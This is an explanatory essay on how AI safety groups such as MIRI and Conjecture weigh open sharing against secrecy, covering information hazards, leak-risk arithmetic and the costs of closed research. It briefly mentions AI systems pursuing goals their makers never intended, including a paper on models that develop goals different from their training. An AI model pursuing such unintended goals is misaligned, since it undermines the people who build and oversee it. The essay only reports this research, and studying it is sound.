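# When open sharing beats information boundaries in AI safety research

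## What is an information boundary, and why do some people argue against it?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse, or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Researchers in companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes have long disagreed about how much of what they learn they should share. The information in question includes research results, strategy (which problems to attack first, whom to lobby), and what members of this small field know about one another.

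An information boundary is a rule or promise that limits who may learn something or what they may do with it. A journalist who hears a fact off the record, for example, knows it but may not print it. Some groups treat information as open by default, sharing it unless someone gives a reason to withhold it, while others treat it as closed by default and withhold it unless someone decides to release it.

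Information boundaries come in four common forms. The simplest is unpublished research, where a team finds something out and does not release it. Outsiders have made no promises and may not know there is anything to ask about.

Compartmentalisation, or "need to know", means dividing information inside a group so that each member learns only what their work requires. In most offices, for example, only the payroll staff can see everyone's salary. Conjecture, an AI safety company, based an internal policy on the expectation that a secret shared with the whole staff would leak.

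Some information boundaries are promises between people. If a friend mentions that she is looking for a new job and asks you to keep it to yourself, she is making a confidentiality request, which asks the hearer not to pass on, or not to use, what the speaker tells them. Such a request is vaguer than it sounds. *Parameters of Privacy* lists several things a person might be agreeing to: to tell nobody directly, to stop the secret spreading beyond a certain number of removes, to keep it from one particular person, or to discuss the matter without giving the particulars. Any of these promises may or may not allow a confidant. The essay's author found having none a burden, because nobody could then help think the situation through. Two people can therefore agree to "keep this private" and understand the promise differently. *Can you keep this confidential?*, an earlier essay in the same series,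 recommends discussing this openly. It also warns that an organisation takes on an "integrity debt" if it promises its clients privacy without checking that its employees can keep a confidence.

A nondisclosure agreement makes a promise of secrecy legally binding. An inventor who wants to show a prototype to a manufacturer asks the manufacturer to sign one first, and can sue if the manufacturer describes the device to a rival.

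These forms differ in who can undo them. A team can publish its own research whenever it likes, and a director can abolish compartments, but a person who has made a promise or signed an agreement needs the other party's consent to get out of it. A group that decides to become more open can therefore change its own habits quickly but may remain bound for years by earlier commitments.

### Information hazards

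People keep secrets for many reasons, including embarrassment and commercial advantage, but the reason AI safety researchers debate most often is the information hazard, or infohazard. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, deliberately excluded false information because the harm it does is obvious and because his subject was the possibility that knowing more can make things worse.

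Accurate information can cause harm in several ways. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Bostrom calls this a data hazard. A general idea can also be dangerous, even without details, because a capable reader can supply them. His example of an idea hazard is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to public information makes it more dangerous, since a person who wants to do harm has many possible methods to choose from and gains from knowing which ones the experts fear.

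Bostrom's category of "development hazard" is the closest to the worry in AI safety. In a development hazard, progress in a field of knowledge produces new capabilities that have bad consequences, whether or not any particular enemy was waiting for them. His example is the quantum and particle physics that laid the theoretical ground for the Manhattan Project. People who had gone into physics for the joy of discovery did much of that work.

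Safety researchers worry that they could be in a similar position. Making an AI system reliable usually requires understanding something about how it learns and reasons, and that understanding may also help capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. If AI systems' power then grows faster than the ability to control it, publishing a safety insight could do more harm than withholding it. This is roughly why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made its research "nondisclosed-by-default".

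Bostrom says outright that his typology catalogues ways in which information can cause harm, without estimating how common or serious the harms are or weighing them against the benefits of information. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-run future, summarised the literature on information hazards for its staff and later published the summary. It recommends the phrase "potential information hazard" for cases where harm is possible but nobody can point to a specific reason to expect it. Much of what AI safety researchers hesitate to share seems to be of this weaker sort.

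### The case for sharing

Some people in and around AI safety think that hesitating to share research is mostly a mistake. In forum discussions, they accept that information hazards exist but argue that these hazards rarely matter. Their argument consists of several claims, some better supported than others.

A formula helps to show where the disagreement lies. In one of the posts that Nonlinear summarised, on risks of human extinction, the value of making a public statement is

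V = ΔI − ΔIH

where ΔI is the rise in the probability of survival because people are better prepared, and ΔIH is the rise in the probability of catastrophe because bad actors have learned something. Advocates of sharing believe that for nearly everything people agonise over, ΔIH is close to zero. They also believe in a cost which the formula leaves out, namely what a group does to itself by maintaining the boundary.

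**Openness by default means that people should share information when they have a reason to**, such as getting help or sparing others duplicated work. Anyone who wants to withhold it then has to justify doing so. The best objection is that a disclosure can't be taken back, while a secret can still be released later. A writer quoted in Nonlinear's summary argues that this calls for extra caution when one is unsure. The objection has force for information that might be very harmful. It is much weaker for a half-formed opinion about strategy, because waiting a year has its own drawbacks and the worst outcome of speaking is usually that somebody disagrees.

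One argument against information boundaries is that they seriously hinder useful work, even within a team. *Two can keep a secret if one is dead so please share*, a set of working guidelines for staff, suggests that anyone unsure how to make progress write three or four paragraphs about the state of the project in a channel that colleagues can read. Most likely, someone will offer help or the writing will make the next step clear. Under a need-to-know rule, a colleague who has the answer can't help because they never see the question, and the person who is stuck doesn't know whom to ask. The guidelines name confidentiality and spoken communication as the two most common reasons information isn't shared, and recommend avoiding confidentiality even at substantial expense. They also mention that outside organisations frequently ask for what they send to be treated as sensitive. Making such a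 request takes almost no effort, but the recipient must then keep track of who may know what.

These guidelines are good evidence of how one team wanted to work. They support the case against compartments more than the case against unpublished research, since a team can share everything internally and publish nothing. Nonlinear's summary gives other reasons not to close research to outsiders: a closed research culture makes less progress, and talented people and funders stay away from a field that looks empty.

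Advocates of sharing argue that boundaries avert little harm, for two reasons. First, a person's exciting strategic insight is usually false, since people overrate their own ideas. Second, a true insight usually matters less than its owner supposes, because the world is closer to equilibrium than it looks and is driven largely by forces the owner does not control. "Equilibrium" here means roughly that if an approach offered a large and easy gain, other people would have had every reason to take it up already. If they have not, ignorance is probably not the only thing stopping them, and telling them about it will not change much. Advocates therefore judge a disclosure by its counterfactual effect, which is how much it changes what would have happened anyway.

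Nonlinear's summary contains a procedure that makes this claim easier to examine. The first step is to check whether the information relates to advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. If it doesn't, there is no need to worry. If it does, the next step is to judge its potency, meaning how large an effect it could have, on how many people and for how long. Information with low potency can be shared. Potent information is then judged on its "counterfactual rarity", which depends on how many others already know it or soon will. If potent information is rare, it makes sense to restrict the information itself; if it is common, it is better to control what people do with it. In these terms, advocates of sharing expect almost all information to lack either potency or rarity. They may well be right for most fields and most people. But AI safety research is about advanced technology and catastrophic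 risk, so the first step never clears it for sharing, and somebody has to judge potency and rarity each time.

**Few people care enough to act on what you think, unless you already have a lot of attention.** This claim rests on the personal experience of someone who became more open about various matters they had been cagey about, and kept finding that nobody cared. No one counted the disclosures or compared them with similar ones that stayed private, and a person whose remark did lead someone to act might never hear of it. Still, the experience is probably common, and anybody who has published a carefully argued document and got no response will recognise it.

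The proviso about attention excludes a famous researcher, and presumably a large AI company whose competitors read every paper on the day it appears. Critics also doubt that attention is as scarce as the claim requires. A start-up with two years of money left has good reason to copy an available design instead of spending six months on alternatives, so a design can spread through an industry even if the person who published it remains obscure.

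Trying to keep an idea secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. No one knows how often this happens. Nonlinear's summary notes that writers on the subject keep returning to the same ten or so stories, and that successful suppression leaves no story to tell. Anecdotes are therefore biased on both sides, since writers on censorship miss the cases in which it worked, just as people who share freely miss the harm they caused without noticing.

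**Advocates of sharing make exceptions for other people's personal information and for weapons technology.** They treat it as obvious that one should not publish private facts about someone else or a method for building a nuclear weapon in a garage. They do not explain why these cases differ from the rest, but one reason is that the general argument depends on readers being sceptical, busy and uninterested. A home address or a working blueprint is dangerous even if nearly all readers ignore it, because one motivated reader can use it to do harm without being persuaded of anything. When the information is about someone else, the harm also falls on that person rather than on whoever decided to share it.

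Put this way, the exceptions cover Bostrom's data hazards fairly well, but people still disagree about whether they cover his idea hazards. A safety insight that might speed up capabilities research falls somewhere between a blueprint and an opinion, and much of the disagreement about AI safety research is over which it resembles more.

### Two kinds of trust

People who keep tight boundaries often say they would share more if they knew whom they could trust. Advocates of sharing distinguish two kinds of trust. One is trust that someone won't harm you, for instance by misusing what you have told them. The other is trust that someone will match your efforts towards a shared goal, so that when you put in a month of work, they do too. Advocates think the second kind is generally more important, because people have limited time and energy and it matters a great deal how they use them.

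An information boundary guards only against misuse. Suppose a researcher is choosing between a collaborator who is perfectly discreet but will never read the draft and one who talks too much but will send back eight pages of comments within the week. A researcher preoccupied with leaks picks the discreet one and loses a year. A boundary may even make it harder to find out who would contribute, since the natural way to learn that is to show people the work and see what they do with it.

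One argument for information boundaries is that alliances can change over small differences. A safety researcher may see someone who founds a company to build highly capable AI as an opponent, then as a friend when the founder invests heavily in safety, then as neither when the founder backs a branch of safety research that the researcher thinks is useless. Both will still know what they told each other while they were friends. So when someone's commitment to the shared goal might lapse, it is worth considering what they could do with the information afterwards. They could do very little with most research notes and opinions about strategy, and for these the ranking of the two kinds of trust by advocates of open sharing seems right. That ranking is weakest for the material they already exempt, where a single breach of trust can do harm that no amount of shared effort would repair.

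## Why have some safety groups kept their research closed by default?

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be closed by default. This was a sharp break with custom in computer science, where researchers usually post their papers online, often before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called it the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work. Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI developer OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would produce data about what happens when a group closes its research.

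MIRI and Conjecture both feared that their work would speed up capabilities research. MIRI put an information boundary around the whole organisation so that colleagues could think freely within it. Conjecture, in its 2022 secrecy policy, also put boundaries between its own staff.

### MIRI's reasons

Most of the reasons that MIRI (2018) gave depend on the unusual kind of research it does, which it calls "deconfusion". This means learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but an undergraduate today need not be, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, thought everyone, including himself, was still similarly confused about what it would mean to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen goal.

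Soares believed half-finished ideas of this kind were of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists lost nothing by skipping the notes and waiting for Maxwell. Soares thought MIRI's results were still at the stage of Faraday's notes. One of them, logical induction, describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, but no engineer building AI systems was using it. He also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

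That last observation could equally be a reason to explain more, and Soares admitted that he and his senior colleagues had never been good at explaining what they were doing. The argument also leaves out readers who are not yet researchers. Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement for discussion in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post on LessWrong, a forum many AI safety researchers use. One reader pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were learning the field from its published work, and that the dedicated ones would read even rough fragments. Another, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, worried about duplicating insights MIRI already had.

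MIRI also wanted to save time. Writing for outsiders takes researchers away from research, and MIRI thought humanity might not have long to solve the problem. People who expect an audience also think a surprising amount about how their work will look to strangers. Soares noted that early-stage science has often come from solitary or isolated people, and that many start-up founders found it useful to work in secret. He didn't consider this a major reason, and it is hard to know how much weight it deserves, because these examples leave out the people who worked in isolation and produced nothing.

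The argument about danger is based on how hard it is to predict where an insight will lead. MIRI compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces a single number with an upper and a lower bound, which shows the user how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so whoever discovered it could publish it without speeding up anyone's AI system. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build a program that recognises cats in photographs without thinking much about probability. MIRI would want everyone to have a theory of safe AI if it turned out like interval arithmetic, but publishing one that turned out like probability theory might do more harm than good, and it could take five or ten years to find out. MIRI therefore favoured delay, potentially for a very long time.

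This is hard to reconcile with the claim that early ideas are no use to outsiders. If other safety researchers can't get much from MIRI's notes, capabilities researchers probably can't either. Both claims can be true only if an idea can be useless today and powerful after years of further work. MIRI did think this, and it accepted that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is very close, its theories have too little time to influence capabilities research and the danger matters less. In 2018 it was unwilling to rely on AGI being that close. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, which by MIRI's own reasoning somewhat weakens the case for long delays.

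MIRI's most original argument is that expecting to publish can keep researchers from pursuing new ideas. If they worry that safety insights could be dangerous, they have to think through the implications of each idea before following it up, which is so tiring that they avoid the idea instead. Soares thought that MIRI's researchers, himself included, were avoiding a wide area that might contain most of the insights they were looking for. A promise of secrecy would let them explore ideas first and decide later whether to release them. As evidence, he reported that MIRI had held closed retreats and set aside closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be released without a lengthy and irritating process. Researchers said that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

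This is plausible, and one of the LessWrong readers recognised the same difficulty in biosecurity. But it is weak evidence that secrecy speeds up research. The reports came from people who already believed in the danger, including Soares. MIRI described no comparison group, such as an equally long retreat whose participants were free to publish. This matters because MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) attributes much of the energy of small research retreats to their novelty and fixed length, which don't depend on secrecy. People can also feel freer to think without having better ideas, and MIRI gave no count of results. Finally, secrecy can remove this inhibition only in researchers who expect that a good idea might be dangerous.

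MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers and to persuade donors. It also expected less outside feedback and the social and administrative burden of keeping secrets. Researchers elsewhere would lose insights they could have built on, though Soares wasn't very worried about that. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting such a policy years earlier. It changed its mind when money became less scarce and it began to think other groups could do outreach better. Despite the drawbacks, it expected its research to go significantly faster overall.

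The policy was looser in practice than the announcement suggests. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and the institute had agreed to make his research agenda an exception. Soares replied that if everyone working on something thought it should obviously be public, it should be made public without much bureaucracy. He wanted to free researchers from having to decide early and did not want to overrule them.

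### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture had a narrower aim and far more detailed rules. Its policy covered only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, not information that was merely embarrassing. This included new techniques for training AI systems faster, and code or theories that could lead to such techniques. It also included Conjecture's interest in a technique that somebody else had already published, because revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

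Conjecture labelled every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. A private project was open to a less strictly defined group, such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Anyone could know about a public project. Conjecture preferred to label whole projects because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred, but this meant withholding some harmless information along with the dangerous parts.

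Suppose a researcher at Conjecture has an idea that might make training faster. She takes it to Connor Leahy, the chief executive and infohazard coordinator. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy has to accept unless he can show why the matter is more complicated. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as a secret. Leahy and the project leader establish what the project covers, who knows about it and who should know. They draw up an access document that lists everyone who knows and any details that members may mention more widely.

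If the researcher wants to bring in a colleague, she asks the project leader and then tells every current member, who may object. Leahy settles any objection, and he can veto a newcomer even when nobody else objects. Until the colleague is on the list, the researcher may say only that she is working on something secret.

Releasing the work takes even more agreement. All the project's members and Leahy must consent before a secret project becomes private. To make it public, all the members must agree, consult trusted people outside the company, and win the approval of a strong majority. Conjecture had in mind well-known safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, though it was still approaching people when it published the policy. Any one member can therefore keep a project closed. Conjecture also asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and would fire anyone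 who leaked on purpose, including senior managers.

Conjecture thought that clear boundaries could lead to more sharing in some places. Two organisations can speak more freely if each knows what the other will keep confidential, and a written rule spares people the awkwardness of refusing to answer a friend. Clear rules have this advantage over the vague confidentiality requests people otherwise make, but it depends on the other organisation having similar rules.

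Readers immediately saw drawbacks. A reader from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, disliked decisions by consensus and predicted that outside advisers would take months over something that should take days. The same reader thought Leahy would find it very hard to plan strategy as the only person who knew every secret, because he couldn't discuss all of them with anyone. Another reader pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to relax the rules on it, because each of them has a veto.

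Conjecture knew that secrecy had drawbacks. One of the considerations behind its policy was the claim that 99 per cent of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that all of their value comes from sharing them. The figure is a guess, but opponents of information boundaries believe something very similar. Unlike them, Conjecture thought that a few ideas would be very harmful to leak and that it is usually unclear beforehand which ones. A group that accepts both claims must either risk sharing the dangerous ideas or withhold much of the brain food. Conjecture mostly withheld, though it let staff discuss an idea freely if it helped safety and seemed very unlikely to advance capabilities.

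### Would thirty people keep a secret?

Conjecture justified its internal compartments by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each person keeps it with probability q, and people leak independently of one another, all n of them keep it with probability qⁿ. Conjecture did this calculation for a company of 30 people, and the same formula gives much better odds for a project of five.

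| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it | All 30 keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture did not say where the percentages in the first column came from or what period they covered, so they only illustrate the point.

The formula holds only if people leak independently. Colleagues share an office, friends, a chat system and habits, so their lapses are probably correlated. In the extreme case, the staff are either all careful or all careless. If there is a 95 per cent chance that they are all careful, the secret has a 95 per cent chance of surviving however many people know it, rather than the 21 per cent the formula gives. Real groups are presumably somewhere in between, in which case the formula exaggerates the danger of telling more people.

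Whom a group tells may matter more than how many people it tells, because some people keep secrets more reliably than others. An average of 95 per cent could describe 30 people who are all fairly reliable, or 27 who never leak and three who leak half the time. The second group keeps the secret only if all three unreliable people stay quiet, which has a probability of 12.5 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the first group. But leaving out those three people would make the secret perfectly safe, while leaving out the other 27 would make it no safer.

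Dividing up information means that fewer people know each secret, but it may also make each of them a little less likely to keep it. Conjecture warned that people who feel stressed or isolated are more likely to break secrecy, and that this risk is greater for someone whose main project is secret. It considered adding a trusted friend to some projects, who would know the outline and offer emotional support.

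Real leaks offer a rough check on the numbers. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, looked at three secrets that came out. One was the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users. Another was the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. In his model, the probability that a secret has come out after t years is

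L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He calculated that p was at least about 4 in a million for the surveillance programme and for Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed an error that affects groups whose size changes, but it does not change these figures.

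The rates look much lower than Conjecture's. Its most optimistic assumption, that each person is 99 per cent reliable, implies a 26 per cent chance that at least one of 30 people will leak. A group of 30 would take about 41 years to reach that chance at the FBI rate, and more than 2,000 years at either of the other two rates.

But Grimes wanted to show that enormous conspiracies are implausible, so he deliberately chose assumptions that made people look more discreet than they probably are. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, though far fewer are likely to have known about the surveillance. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, though only 28 analysts did the microscopic hair comparisons that were part of the scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 in his formula raises the rate to about 0.44 per cent per person per year, at which 30 people would reach Conjecture's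 26 per cent in roughly two and a half years. Twenty-eight is too low, because the FBI's problems went well beyond hair, but the result clearly depends on a guess about how many people knew.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which may make people seem more likely to leak than they are, as he acknowledged. But he also counted only leaks large enough to expose a scandal. Conjecture was worried about much smaller ones, such as a hint to a friend at another company, which are surely more common and may leave no trace. His model also assumes that leaks are independent, as does his follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, so neither can show whether they are.

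Conjecture was probably right that a secret becomes less safe as more people learn it, but nobody has good figures for how fast. A leak also has no effect if the person who hears the idea ignores it, and calculations of leak risk don't account for how often that happens.

### The case for publishing almost nothing

A contributor to LessWrong went much further in 2024 and argued that people should publish almost nothing about AI. The contributor reasoned that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) than are trying to make it safe, even though safety is the harder task and safety researchers need to succeed first. People should therefore ask whether publishing something would help safety more than capabilities, and the contributor thought the answer was almost always no. Even research into how AI systems work inside would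 fail this test, because a developer could use it to build stronger systems.

On this view, the small size of a person's contribution doesn't excuse it, because the overall risk depends on many small contributions and each person can at least avoid adding to it. Repeating an idea that is already public can still do harm, because hardly anyone has noticed every public idea that would be useful to them. Trusted safety researchers could go on talking privately, but the contributor admitted that no infrastructure for this existed and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves.

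This argument challenges the claim that most disclosures have little counterfactual effect, because it implies that even a very small effect matters. But a small effect is a reason for silence only if publishing helps capabilities more than safety, and the imbalance in numbers doesn't establish that. A small field may gain proportionately more from one good idea than a large, rich field that already has plenty. The contributor replied that safety researchers tend to be more rational and so are more likely to already have the ideas they need. That seems optimistic, and the contributor gave no evidence for it.

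Other people on the forum thought the argument greatly overestimated how easy it is to help capabilities by accident. They replied that good ideas about capabilities are hard to come up with, and that there are so many ideas around that researchers ignore any without strong experimental evidence or a respected backer. Knowledge of which ideas work is scarce, they argued, and someone who had tested a trick for faster training would know they were doing capabilities research. Another objection was that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking under paranoid secrecy. The exchange contained mostly impressions, with little evidence on whether published safety research has sped up capabilities.

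### What became of the two policies

MIRI's closed research did not go well. After a year, MIRI (2019) reported that progress was steady but slower than expected, and Soares was disappointed not to have had more exciting results. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been trying to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to make safe than the usual machine learning methods. Soares could not say whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He did not mention secrecy as a possible cause, and most of MIRI's other research stayed closed too.

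By the start of 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than the leaders expected. They now hoped to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people. They again did not blame secrecy for the research's failure, though a member of staff acknowledged that MIRI had communicated its research poorly, partly because it chose to keep the work secret.

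Secrecy may still have contributed to the failure. Outside readers might have found a flaw in the theory sooner or suggested a better way to do the work, and MIRI had predicted in 2018 that it would lose such feedback. But the project was a long shot from the beginning, and most attempts to replace a field's dominant method probably fail whether or not anyone publishes them. The outcome is clearer, though still weak, evidence against MIRI's prediction that secrecy would make its research significantly faster, because two years of disappointingly slow progress would have been less likely if the effect had been large.

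Some of the drawbacks that MIRI predicted are hard to see in its record. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten researchers in two years, and it hired eight, with a ninth about to start. Donors gave it more than $6 million in 2020, most of it from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. But MIRI already had a reputation and loyal supporters, and a new group that published nothing might have found it much harder to attract researchers or donors.

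MIRI did publish some work in those years, including *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and several co-authors about AI systems that develop goals different from the ones their makers trained them for. MIRI was extremely happy with the conversations and research that the paper prompted elsewhere, an effect closed work could not have had. But researchers tend to publish what they already understand well enough to explain, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the rest. Comparing its published work with its closed work is therefore partly a comparison of finished ideas with unfinished ones.

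There is less evidence about the effects of Conjecture's policy. The company still published some work, including a retrospective on its first eight months in November 2022 and a proposal for safer AI systems, called Cognitive Emulation, the following February. Conjecture had promised its staff that it would review the policy every quarter. One reader asked for a public follow-up after six months, but noted that it might be hard to write one without leaking something. In June 2023 critics complained that Conjecture had grown too quickly before showing promising research results. Outsiders can't easily assess this complaint, because a company can't easily show the results of secret projects, whether they are good or bad.

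The same difficulty limits what anyone can learn from the experiment that Clark welcomed in 2018. Outsiders know that MIRI closed its research and that its main project failed. To tell whether secrecy was to blame, they would need to read the unpublished work and judge whether it was ever dangerous and whether it contained a mistake that an outsider would have spotted. The people who worked under that secrecy are best placed to say how it affected the research, and some of MIRI's former staff have described the experience.

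## What do information boundaries cost a safety research group?

Information boundaries keep questions from colleagues who could answer them. They can also distort judgement, which worries critics of closed research at least as much, because people who keep an idea secret have few ways to find out whether it is any good.

One researcher joined the AI safety field convinced that people should keep dangerous ideas secret. By 2023, after seeing how secrecy worked in practice, he opposed nearly all of it. He still thought that anyone who discovered how to train AI systems a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet, and he proposed tests for recognising such cases. But he believed that most people who think they have a dangerous idea are wrong, and that secrecy keeps them from finding this out.

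### How a secret idea escapes criticism

Suppose a safety researcher thinks of a change to the training process that might halve the computing power needed to build an AI system. The idea seems dangerous, so she tells nobody the details. She would normally search the literature to see whether anyone had tried it, but searching is tedious, and she has little reason to bother because she doesn't plan to develop the idea.

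She doesn't test the idea either, because a rigorous experiment would take a lot of time and her colleagues might disapprove of it as capabilities research. But it is hard to tell whether such an idea works without trying it. Many clever ideas in machine learning have failed or worked only on small systems, while some of the most successful sounded stupid to almost everyone at first. She thinks of her idea as "big, if true", and because she never sees evidence against it, she gradually forgets the "if". She also concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to come up with, so she treats the next one the same way.

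A year later she tells a colleague the secret, and he recognises it at once. Somebody published the method several years ago, but other people got mixed results, so it never caught on and she hadn't heard of it. People had told the critic many times that they had something extremely hazardous, and when they finally explained it, it had been in the public literature for years.

Even a thorough search might not have helped her, because negative results are hard to publish. An apparent gap in the literature may be an obvious idea that several doctoral students tried without success. To find out, she would have had to ask someone who worked on training methods, which she couldn't do because of the secrecy.

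The critic's experience shows that people do misjudge their ideas in this way, but not how often. He gave no count, and he could judge only the ideas that people eventually agreed to explain to him, which may have been the ones that worried them least. People also overlook earlier work for reasons other than secrecy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a complaint from researchers who study how computers process language. They say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, keep "rediscovering" existing methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream academic conferences. But a newcomer who posts a rediscovery online will probably hear about the earlier work fairly soon, while the researcher who kept an idea secret waited a year to hear and might never have found out.

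### Status and power

If the researcher had published her idea and been wrong, she would have been somewhat embarrassed. Hinting at a secret instead suggests that she is clever enough to have had a powerful idea and responsible enough to keep it to herself, and colleagues can't dispute either point without knowing the idea. The critic compared this to a market where nobody can bet against a share, so its price stays too high. People therefore have a reason to exaggerate the danger of their ideas, even if they don't notice they're doing it.

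Access to secrets can become a mark of rank. Managers see more secrets than junior staff and usually decide what counts as hazardous, and a place on a secret project shows that the organisation trusts you. This would do little harm if the people with the highest standing were also the best judges of danger, but the critic thought that in practice status usually counted for more than judgment.

Information boundaries let leaders justify decisions with reasons that nobody else may examine. A director who says that a decision depends on hazardous information may well be sincere, but the staff can't point out mistakes in the reasoning. A dishonest director could use the same excuse to stop employees from comparing notes about misconduct.

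A common remedy is to let a small group of trusted experts see everything, much as Conjecture wanted well-known safety researchers to advise on releases. The critic expected such a group to get more requests than it could handle. He also doubted that the established figures in a young field would produce most of its important ideas. Einstein made his early discoveries while working as a patent clerk, and he could hardly have made them if a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Likewise, if the machine learning experts of 2012 had shared their advances only with one another, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been excluded, and progress would have been far slower.

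That last example would support secrecy as a way to slow AI progress only if capabilities researchers kept the secrets, and they have mostly been happy to share. When safety researchers keep their own work private, they mainly slow down safety research, which is already the smaller field.

A LessWrong contributor who had spent much of a career around secrets argued that a group can rarely stop information from spreading but can slow it down, and tends to slow it most among its own allies. Safety researchers are spread across many small organisations and have to wonder who is allowed to know what. A large developer that gets hold of the same idea can announce it to all its staff in an internal newsletter. Safety researchers would then lose their main advantage, their ability to take up a new idea and change direction quickly. The contributor gave no example of this happening to an AI safety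 idea, and large developers don't always circulate information so freely, as OpenAI's internal rules show.

### Working under secrecy

Keeping other people's secrets takes effort even when everyone involved is friendly. One LessWrong writer started many conversations with 5 to 25 minutes of discussion about what each person could repeat, and he regularly turned down information that came with strict conditions. He could manage not to mention a secret, but he found it much harder to work out what he would have said if he had never heard it. He once saw a researcher start discussing secrecy with a friend and realise after ten minutes that the researcher's own reasons were confidential.

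MIRI's 2018 announcement described a boundary around the whole institute, but Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalled much stricter rules, with boundaries inside it too. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might have to reveal that they were on one. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and shared a social circle with MIRI.) Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who would introduce people with similar projects. Taylor wrote that people also discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question openly would make it arrive sooner.

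Taylor's most serious criticism of these rules, made in her follow-up *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), is that staff and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary because the information they needed was also secret. For example, she recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already public and that somebody only had to put them together. He wouldn't say how, since that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She pointed out that secret knowledge can sometimes be checked. Mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries hid their methods but proved they had them by winning contests. She wrote that nobody at MIRI offered a comparable demonstration.

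Soares answered that he had not meant to say this was likely, and had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him in several places, and he recalled regular miscommunication between them. He disputed her account of what he had said about plans for AI, but not the rule against asking colleagues about their work. A private conversation from four years earlier is hard to reconstruct, but a misunderstanding this basic might not have lasted so long if Taylor had felt free to ask her colleagues whether Soares had told them the same thing.

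Other readers argued about the rule itself. One thought it was crazy to keep secrets from people who had joined MIRI because they understood the danger, since the institute needed them to be as productive as possible. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely limit each person to what they need to know, because even trustworthy people occasionally slip up and the limits reduce the damage when they do. A third suggested that an organisation should set its rules before it discovers anything dangerous, because afterwards it may be too late to introduce them.

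These are reasonable defences of compartments in general, but this rule still seems hard to justify. As Taylor observed, it concealed only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that would tell an outsider almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let researchers say that their work was secret without giving details, as Conjecture later did. Some MIRI researchers may have liked the stricter rule because saying nothing is simpler than remembering what is allowed, but as Taylor remembers it, they had no choice.

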